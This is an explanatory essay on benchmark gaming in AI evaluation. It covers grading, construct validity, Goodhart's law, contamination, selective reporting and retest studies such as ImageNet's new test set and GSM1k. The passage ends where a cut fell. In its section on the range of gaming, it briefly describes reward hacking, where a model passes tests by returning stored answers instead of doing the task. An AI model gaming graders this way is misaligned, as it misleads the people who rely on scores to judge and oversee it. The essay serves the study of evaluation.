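# Benchmark gaming and the choice between realistic and artificial tasks in AI evaluation

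## What is a benchmark, and what counts as gaming one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions, programming exercises, puzzles or office work, and people use the scores to compare AI systems. Benchmark gaming means raising a system's score without an equal improvement in the ability the score is meant to measure.

Benchmarking is older than today's language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it). According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, one of the oldest benchmarks in machine learning is TIMIT, about five hours of recorded speech from a 1986 programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. AI research had a reputation for promising more than it delivered, and the programme's manager, Charles Wayne, wanted results that funders could check. He had a government standards institute prepare shared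 speech data and judged his programme by performance on it. Researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour. This sped up research, but it also gave them far more chances to tune a system to the test instead of to speech.

### From prompt to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. In one problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function named incr_list and a description saying that it should return the list with every element increased by 1. The model also sees two worked examples, the simpler of which turns the list 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4. It then has to write the rest of the function, which can be done in one line.

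The software that gives a model its prompts, tools and environment is called the harness, or often a scaffold. HumanEval's harness is simple. It assembles the prompt, collects the model's text until the model starts on something new, and runs the result in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. Harnesses matter much more for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a file editor or a browser. Testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved two models' scores on one test of software repair, GPT-5's by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

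A benchmark also needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. HumanEval uses unit tests, small programs that call the model's function with chosen inputs and check its output. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an attempt counts only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues chose unit tests over comparing the model's text with a reference answer because many different programs can do the same job. They also found that a standard measure of text similarity often rated wrong programs above right ones.

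Then someone has to turn passes and failures into a score, and there is more freedom in this than one might expect. Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. They drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the 200 are all wrong. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved it in 17% of attempts. The formula gives about an 85% chance that at least one of ten attempts is right. Over the whole set, the same model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

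The last part is the public comparison, usually a ranking called a leaderboard. It only works if everyone ran the test the same way, and often they did not. Epoch AI compared four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that is among the simplest benchmarks to run, and found that they used different prompts and settings. When it varied the prompts and settings on one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that cannot be distinguished from chance with only 198 questions. A two-point lead on such a leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

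### What the score is supposed to measure

Researchers test whether a model can add 1 to each element of a list because they want to know whether it can program. The ability or tendency that a benchmark is meant to measure is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct rather than something else. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly.

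*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. It separates the construct, which it calls the "phenomenon", from the task and the metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Both the task and the metric can make scores depend on something other than the construct. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a special output format, so a model that reasons well may lose points for its formatting. The AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured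 what it was supposed to.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers three questions for readers who have no time for the theory: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? HumanEval matches the claim that "Codex can often write a short, self-contained function from a clear description", but not the broader claim that "Codex can program".

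### Compass and certificate

Readers can take a benchmark score as an absolute level, such as success on 70% of tasks of that kind, or use it only to rank models. The ranking can be reliable even when the level is not. When Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same ranking.

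*Compass and certificate* (Koyejo, 2026) builds on that result to explain why people keep having the same arguments about benchmarks. A team developing a model uses a benchmark as a compass, to check whether the latest change helped. The benchmark then has to rank versions correctly, but the scores themselves can be off. Someone deciding whether a system is ready for use needs a certificate, which requires the score itself to be meaningful. Evaluation theorists have called these two uses formative and summative evaluation since the 1960s. Critics who call benchmarks broken and researchers who defend them can both be right, because the critics are usually thinking of the certificate and the defenders of the compass.

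Mistakes also affect different people depending on how a benchmark is used. A team that misreads a benchmark while using it to guide development loses a training cycle. When a benchmark is used to decide whether a system is acceptable and the system wrongly passes, the people harmed are users who had no part in the measurement. A company can run a pilot before it commits to a system, but a regulator often has to set its standard in advance, and developers will optimise for whatever the rule contains. The problem Koyejo describes begins when people apply a score from one use to the other without new evidence.

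Benchmark rankings are still not reliable by default, because they survive some changes in testing conditions and not others. The ImageNet result shows only that rankings held up on a new, harder test set for the same task. It does not cover cases where some developers prepare for the test more than others.

### The range of gaming

A benchmark has been gamed when scores on it have risen by more than the construct it is meant to measure, whatever anyone's motive. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure gets worse once people aim at it, does not require bad faith either.

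Ordinary improvement is the most harmless way to raise a benchmark score. A model that learns from more and better code writes better programs everywhere, including on HumanEval, and its higher score reflects the improvement the benchmark is meant to measure.

Training on the test task is harder to judge. It means using training material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its questions. Chen and colleagues did this openly when they gave Codex further training on correct standalone functions, the format HumanEval uses, and its single-attempt score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. The gain is plain improvement if the construct is writing standalone functions, but if the construct is programming, some of the gain is probably familiarity with the format, and we can't tell how much from the score alone. Koyejo thinks such training isn't cheating but still distorts comparisons between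 developers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a much more extreme version, in which a model invents puzzles like those in a benchmark, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on its own reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in the real test is new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened to its earlier puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally".

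Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect text and code in bulk from the internet, where test questions also appear. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid this. Their training data came from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, where more than ten public collections already held solutions to problems from a single programming contest site. A developer could also add the answers on purpose, and the resulting score might look no different.

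Selective reporting leaves the model unchanged. A developer runs several set-ups and publishes the most flattering result. The chosen set-up might allow more attempts per problem, use a harness built around the developer's own model, or use a benchmark that happens to suit it. Someone has to decide to do this, though they may sincerely convince themselves that the choice is fair. Repeated testing has a similar effect even when nobody decides to mislead. A team tries many versions and keeps those that score higher, gradually fitting its system to the test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants in four puzzle competitions received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Each score revealed a little about tasks that no entrant had seen.

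Finally, the model may exploit the grader by satisfying it without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. Suppose the tests for incr_list used only the two lists in the description. A function that recognised those lists and returned stored answers would pass without adding 1 to any element. This can happen without the developer wanting it or knowing about it. Graders can also reject good solutions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, and failed the test. Such errors lower scores, so they are not gaming, but both problems arise because the grader checks for something slightly different from success.

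### What makes a task realistic

One response to these problems is to test models on real work. A realistic task comes from, or closely copies, work that people do outside the test. An artificial task is invented for testing, and a small, simple one is called a toy task. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part.

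Realism, however, has several parts: where the task came from, how fully it is specified, what environment the model works in, how long the work is, and who grades it. A benchmark can be realistic in some of these ways but not others, as HumanEval and three other benchmarks show.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns software repairs into tasks. The researchers started with about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed to 12 open-source Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with tests. The model gets the user's report and the code from before the repair, and must write its own change. At least one test that failed before must now pass, and the tests of existing functions must still pass.

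ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles that François Chollet began in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. Solving the puzzles takes no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting and the persistence of objects.

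GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark for many kinds of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. A model might have to produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file, and other people in the same occupation compare its version with a human's without knowing which is which.

| | HumanEval | SWE-bench | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | GDPval |
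|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Written for the test | Real reports and repairs | Invented puzzles | Professionals' own work |
| Specification | Full, often with examples | Whatever the user wrote, 195 words on average | Rule left unstated, usually two to five examples | Full, with all context in the prompt |
| Environment | A single prompt | A codebase, 438,000 lines on average | Grids of up to 30 by 30 cells | A request, often with reference files |
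| Length | A few lines of code | About 33 changed lines on average | From half a minute to a few minutes for a person | 7 hours on average for a professional |
| Grader | Unit tests | The project's own tests | Comparison with the correct grid | Professionals, blind |

No column is entirely realistic or entirely artificial. SWE-bench uses real problems and real code, but it grades changes by running tests, while a project's maintainer would also check that a change is readable and fits the rest of the code. Its environment was also less realistic at first than the table suggests. Models in 2023 could not take in a whole codebase, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick the files for the prompt. In one setting, the program missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks.

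GDPval's tasks are realistic in their origin, length and grader, but artificial in how fully they are specified. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt contains the full context, while in working life it often takes effort to find out what the job is. They also left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive tacit knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest set of ARC-AGI puzzles, consists of small invented games unlike office work, but the player receives no instructions and has to discover the goal by trying things out. In that one respect it is closer to a real job than GDPval is.

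Realistic grading has drawbacks. Tests take little effort to run and produce the same result every time, but they can reject good answers that nobody foresaw. Expert graders can recognise such answers, but each GDPval comparison took them over an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The amount of detail in a task's instructions, by contrast, is easy to vary without changing anything else. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from their prompts, the models did worse on otherwise identical professional tasks.

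## Why does a measure get worse once people aim at it?

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. A country's money supply can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

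At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he says he meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. He adds, though people who quote the law usually leave this out, that authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, so they may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the numbers.

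Britain soon provided a clearer example, which Goodhart describes in *Whither Now?* (1997). The government elected in 1979 built its financial strategy around a target for £M3, a broad count of money that includes bank deposits. The Bank had warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was not reliable enough for this. A control known as the "corset" limited how fast banks could grow, and some business had moved outside the banks to avoid it. When the government lifted the corset in the summer of 1980, that business returned, and £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. Incomes did not surge then or later, so the relationship that had made £M3 look like a good target no longer held.

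Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In Chicago, he noted, people trusted census figures more than vote counts, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

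His example from education is very close to benchmark gaming. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score improved. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Most people found this scandalous but still debated whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. In AI evaluation, the first practice corresponds to contamination and the second to training on the test task.

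The wording most people quote today came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which does less to distinguish between students the more everyone expects to get one. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but claims more. Goodhart described a tendency, while Strathern's wording suggests that a measure is either good or ruined, even though a benchmark score can lose some information and still be useful.

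### A test program that compilers outgrew

Computer makers had this problem long before language models. In 1989, SPEC, a consortium of manufacturers, published ten programs for comparing the speed of their machines. The result on each program was how many times faster a machine ran it than an older reference computer. The overall score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten results, which is the tenth root of their product.

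One of the programs, matrix300, did arithmetic on large tables of numbers. SPEC had included it to test the computer's memory, because the processor constantly had to fetch numbers that were not in its small, fast cache. Manufacturers then began to use compilers (software that turns a program into machine instructions) that split the calculation into blocks small enough for the cache. This made matrix300 run at least five times faster on some machines, and ten times faster in some reports. A fivefold gain on one program in ten raises the geometric mean by 17%, and a tenfold gain raises it by 26%, even if the other nine run no faster.

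*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, from a set of teaching materials on computer design, compares an IBM workstation's results with an ordinary compiler and with an enhanced one. When using the enhanced compiler, the testers switched on special settings only for matrix300 and one similar program.

Splitting a calculation into blocks is a useful technique that would have benefited customers who worked with large matrices, so this was not simply cheating. But the SPECmark overstated the gain for everyone else, and matrix300 no longer tested the memory system. SPEC left matrix300 out of the 1992 suite, which had twice as many programs. Scores for scientific calculation were much lower, mainly because of this omission. SPEC also introduced baseline rules to limit how much special compiler tuning manufacturers could use.

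### Four ways for a score and an ability to come apart

Monetary targets, school tests and matrix300 did not all fail for the same reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In each, someone cares about a goal but can only observe a proxy for it, and the relationship between the two breaks down when people optimize the proxy. With a benchmark, the goal is the construct it is meant to measure, and the proxy is the score.

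The simplest mechanism is *regressional*. A score is partly ability and partly error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will not usually be the best players. Similarly, the top model on a test of 198 science questions is probably both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure, even when nobody is gaming it.

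An *extremal* failure happens when scores move into a range where their old relationship to the thing being measured no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, suppose that 5 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems had faulty tests that rejected every correct program. This would barely matter while models solved half of the problems. But a model that always wrote correct programs would score 97%, and a model could only score higher by writing programs with the same mistakes as the tests, so a score above 97% would be a sign of worse programming.

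In a *causal* failure, someone changes something that was correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn to grade other models' answers, gives the example of long answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A grader that learns this pattern will give high marks for length, and a developer who trains for those marks will get longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the measure, such as a teacher changing pupils' grades. Contamination has much the same effect, since it raises a model's score without improving its ability.

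The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with goals of its own. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A benchmark's maker wants to find out which model is best, but each developer wants its own model to come first, so developers have a reason to look for weaknesses the maker missed. The model can also be the second party, as in reward hacking. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

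*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to deal with, because a reader who knows roughly how large the errors are can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. The other three are harder because the relationship between score and ability changes, and past data may not reveal the change beforehand.

### How far to discount a high score

In the simplest model in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, the score is the goal plus random noise. Suppose AI systems' abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of systems lie between 40 and 60. The benchmark adds an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. If a system scores 70, how able should we expect it to be?

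The answer is less than 70, because systems with an ability of 66 are more common than systems with an ability of 74. More of the 70s therefore come from weaker systems with good luck than from stronger systems with bad luck. To find out how much less, we compare variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. Ability contributes 100 and error contributes 25, so ability accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variation in scores. We should therefore believe 80% of the system's 20-point lead over the average:

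expected ability = 50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66

Now suppose developers start gaming the benchmark, some much more than others, and this raises the standard deviation of the error from 5 to 10. Ability and error then contribute equally to the variation in scores. We should expect only half of the lead to reflect ability, so a score of 70 now implies an expected ability of 60.

Larger errors also make comparisons between systems less reliable. Suppose one system scores 70 and another scores 60. If the error has a standard deviation of 5, there is about a 90% chance that the first system is really better. If the standard deviation is 10, the chance falls to about 69%, so someone who chose the first system for its higher score would be wrong almost one time in three instead of one in ten.

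These figures assume that gaming lowers scores as much as it raises them, which is generous because people game benchmarks to raise their scores. If gaming also added 8 points on average, the mean score would be 58, and a score of 70 would imply an expected ability of 56. A reader who knew about the 8 points could subtract them. The variation around that average is harder to correct, because the reader can't tell from the score alone who gained more or less than average.

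### The best of ten equal versions

Selection can inflate a score even if no one tries to exploit the benchmark. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model and tests each one, with a random error in each score that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Some versions will score a little too high and others a little too low. The developer keeps the version with the highest score, and that score is probably too high.

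Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will be about 3 points too high on average, even though every individual test was fair. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1 point with two to 5 points with a hundred. If the developer retests the winner on new questions, the extra points should disappear.

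Choosing the best-scoring version is still a sensible way to build a better model when the versions really differ. If their true abilities also had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score about 4.4 points above the average version, and roughly half of that lead would be real. But publishing the winning score as if it came from a single test is a mistake. A developer who tries many private versions on a public chatbot leaderboard and publishes only the best gets a score inflated by luck, which gives them an unfair advantage over a competitor who submits one version.

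In practice the bonus is often smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because it comes only from errors that differ between versions, and versions that answer the same questions share some of their error. If the questions happen to be unusually easy, for example, every version scores higher, which does not help the developer choose a lucky one.

The same effect may explain part of what Goodhart saw in 1975. Central banks had picked the measure of money with the best past record from several candidates. Some of that record was probably chance, so the chosen measure's performance was likely to drop more than the others', even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour.

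### Effort moves to the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding a measure can do harm even when the measure is accurate. Their paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, is about employment contracts, but the reasoning applies to anyone who has several things to do and gets credit for only some of them.

In the simplest case, a worker divides their effort between two tasks. The employer cares about both but can measure only one, and pays a bonus based on that measurement. If the measured task were the only one, the main drawback of a large bonus would be risk, since it makes the worker's pay depend on luck in the measurement. With two tasks, the bonus also draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

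Let b₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and b₂ the value of the same amount of effort on the unmeasured task. Let s be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus rate for the employer is then

(b₁ − s·b₂) / (1 + k)

where k is larger when the measurement is noisier or the worker dislikes risk more. Suppose that both tasks are equally valuable. If the worker gives up half a unit of one for each unit of the other, the top of the fraction is only half of what it would be without the second task. If the trade is one for one, the best bonus is zero and the employer should pay a fixed salary. But if practice at the measured task makes the other task easier, s is negative, and the employer should offer a larger bonus than before.

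Holmström and Milgrom discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. These teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* reports that when the government measured waiting times in English emergency departments, some hospitals brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled scheduled operations for the period of measurement. Emergency patients may have been seen faster, but the figures left out the people whose operations were cancelled.

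The same thing can also happen in AI development without cheating. For example, a laboratory might have 100 weeks of research time and two skills to improve, only one of which is on the benchmark. If a model's level at each skill is ten times the square root of the weeks spent on it, an even split brings both skills to about 71. Spending all the time on the benchmark skill brings it to 100 but leaves the other at zero. The benchmark score is accurate and the 29-point gain is real, but the two levels now add up to 100 instead of about 141.

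In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a related argument to AI benchmarks. In their model, an evaluator wants AI systems to be good at everything society needs but knows only some of those tasks. The developer sees how the evaluator will score models and builds whichever model will score highest. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves out some that society needs, there are always possible circumstances in which the developer's best choice is worse for society than another model it could have built. Preventing contamination does not solve this, because the developer is responding to which tasks are on the list. They propose keeping developers uncertain about which tasks will count.

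This result shows that a published benchmark can misdirect effort, but not that every one does, or by how much. Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed salary also depends on workers doing some of the unmeasured task without a bonus. AI developers often have a similar reason to work on what a benchmark doesn't measure, because customers will notice if a high-scoring model is bad at ordinary work. How much harm the benchmark does depends on how strong those other incentives are, and on how far work aimed at the benchmark also improves performance on other tasks.

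### How large is the loss?

These arguments all imply that a score will lose some information once people aim at it, but we can't work out from them how much. Campbell noticed exceptions, such as the American cost-of-living index, which seemed relatively resistant to distortion even though officials relied on it in making decisions. He wanted researchers to find out how such statistics stayed reliable.

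How much a measure worsens depends partly on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which a measure is a goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that a higher score still indicates higher ability, but the gain in ability is on average smaller than the gain in score. When extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme ability, the law is strong, and among the very highest scores, higher scores indicate *lower* ability.

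A small change to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Ability still has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the error has a standard deviation of 5. But now one developer in a hundred has trained a model of average ability on the answers, and that model scores 95 regardless of its ability. A model that wasn't trained on the answers would reach 95 only about 3 times in 100,000. A score of 95 is therefore almost certainly the result of leaked answers, and the expected ability behind it is about 50, while a score of 75 implies an expected ability of about 70. The benchmark still works well for nearly every model, but it fails for the one at the top of the leaderboard, which gets the most attention.

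The effect on rankings also depends on which developers game the benchmark. Suppose gaming adds an average of 10 points to the scores on each of two benchmarks. On the first, every system gains exactly 10 points, so the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. On the second, half of the systems gain 20 points and the rest gain nothing, so a system with an ability of 50 can score 70 and outrank a system with an ability of 60 that gained nothing. Because the average inflation is the same on both benchmarks, the only way to tell the two cases apart is to retest the systems on tasks that no developer could prepare for.

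## When scores are inflated, do they still rank models correctly?

Retesting models on tasks that nobody could prepare for takes a lot of work, so few people do it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did it for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, and CIFAR-10, which has very small pictures of ten kinds. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and often tuned their models directly on the test images, so any damage from repeated testing should have shown up in these two benchmarks.

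### New photographs for old models

Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and took only ones uploaded at around the same time. Paid online workers looked at 48 photographs at a time and ticked those that showed a given object. The researchers mixed in some of the original test images to see how often workers ticked them, then picked 10,000 new photographs with a similar pattern of ticks. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did the labellers' job, and the team assembled 2,000 new pictures.

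Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order barely moved. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, came 64th both times, and the old leader came third in what was practically a tie. A straight line predicts a model's new ImageNet accuracy from its old one very well:

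new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test should get 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% should get 68.6%. Both scores are much lower, but the gap between the models grows from 10 points to about 11. Gaps grew even more on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, meaning that each point of difference on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one.

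With 10,000 images, chance explains a point or so of the drop in scores at most. Repeated use of the old test, which most people would have blamed, doesn't fit the results, because later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new test. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if reuse had caused the drop, their lead should have shrunk.

Recht and colleagues therefore suspected the photographs. They built two more test sets from the same pool, again with correct labels. On the photographs that workers ticked most often (93% of the time on average), the models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. On photographs with an average of 85%, they scored 3 points lower, and on those in the main experiment, with an average of 73%, 12 points lower. A detail of how the team chose photographs had changed accuracy by 14 points, about the whole range of accuracy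 among the convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) that came after AlexNet.

The paper includes a simple model of how a harder test can leave the order intact, although Recht and colleagues don't claim that it is the true explanation. Each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

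where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take σ = 1 and two networks with skills of 1 and 0.5. On a test with μ = 0 they score 76% and 64%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5 they score 64% and 50%. Those drops of 12 and 14 points are close to what happened on ImageNet, and here no network has overfitted (fitted itself to the particular test images).

This also weakens the argument that repeated testing isn't to blame. If a harder test widens the gaps between models by itself, a slope of 1.11 doesn't rule out some overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they also could not have detected an equal loss from overfitting in every model. Their formula preserves the ranking only because it assumes the test is equally difficult for every model. That assumption would fail for a network that had seen some of the test images during training.

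### Competitions with a hidden second test

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a way to check for overfitting without recreating an old test set. Entrants can test themselves repeatedly against a public leaderboard, but the final ranking comes from separate data that the organisers use only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting.

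Inflated scores can sometimes change the ranking, even at the top. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest in particle physics with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The winner's first place held up when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data.

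A fall like that can happen by chance, without overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021) retested entries to the search-engine benchmark of the same name on 45 held-back queries and found that the public leader's expected rank was third or fourth. But the public test had 5,793 queries, and with only 45, chance alone can easily push the best system down a few places.

### A data set built to be unlike ImageNet

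Testing whether ImageNet had steered the whole field towards designs that suit only ImageNet requires more than new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built *ImageNot*, a data set of the same size that differs in almost every other way. ImageNet has 147 classes of dog, while ImageNot's classes are arbitrary and none appear in ImageNet. People checked ImageNet's labels by hand, but software picked ImageNot's pictures from a web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, so ImageNot's labels contain far more errors.

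Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. They gave each design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, because researchers who know the expected order might otherwise keep tuning until it appears. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both data sets the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet.

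This result is impressive, but nine landmark designs from across a decade are easier to rank than nine rivals from one year. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention earlier work in which rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller, older data sets. Every design in their experiment learned from the same pictures, whereas developers of language models each choose their own training data and usually keep it secret.

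### A twin for a school arithmetic test

Contamination is a more serious worry for language models than for image classifiers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured its effect on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the answers differed.

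The new test seems to match the old one well. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was not harder.

Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models between April and July 2024. The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models scored almost as well on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

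Even the models whose scores fell most could do arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size. GSM8K scores still separated strong models from weak ones, but because the drops were so uneven, they didn't reliably rank models that were close together.

Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of overfitting. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers. That would make contamination less of a problem for leading models on easy tests, but not on tests that are still hard for them.

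### When some models have practised more

GSM1k can show that a model has memorised old questions, but a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on both the old test and GSM1k. Developers can provide such training in many ways, such as mixing exam-style questions into the training text or choosing the text according to how well small trial models trained on it do on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, in which a program scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and the developer keeps the top 10% of the text.

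Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much this distorts comparisons. They took 56 base models, which have been through the initial training on text but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They tested these on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this formula to the scores:

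A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy and C is compute, the amount of computation used in the initial training. Models below a threshold c only guess and score r, and above it accuracy rises with log C at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices in their reports, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the difference in accuracy between newer and older models with the same compute, and newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

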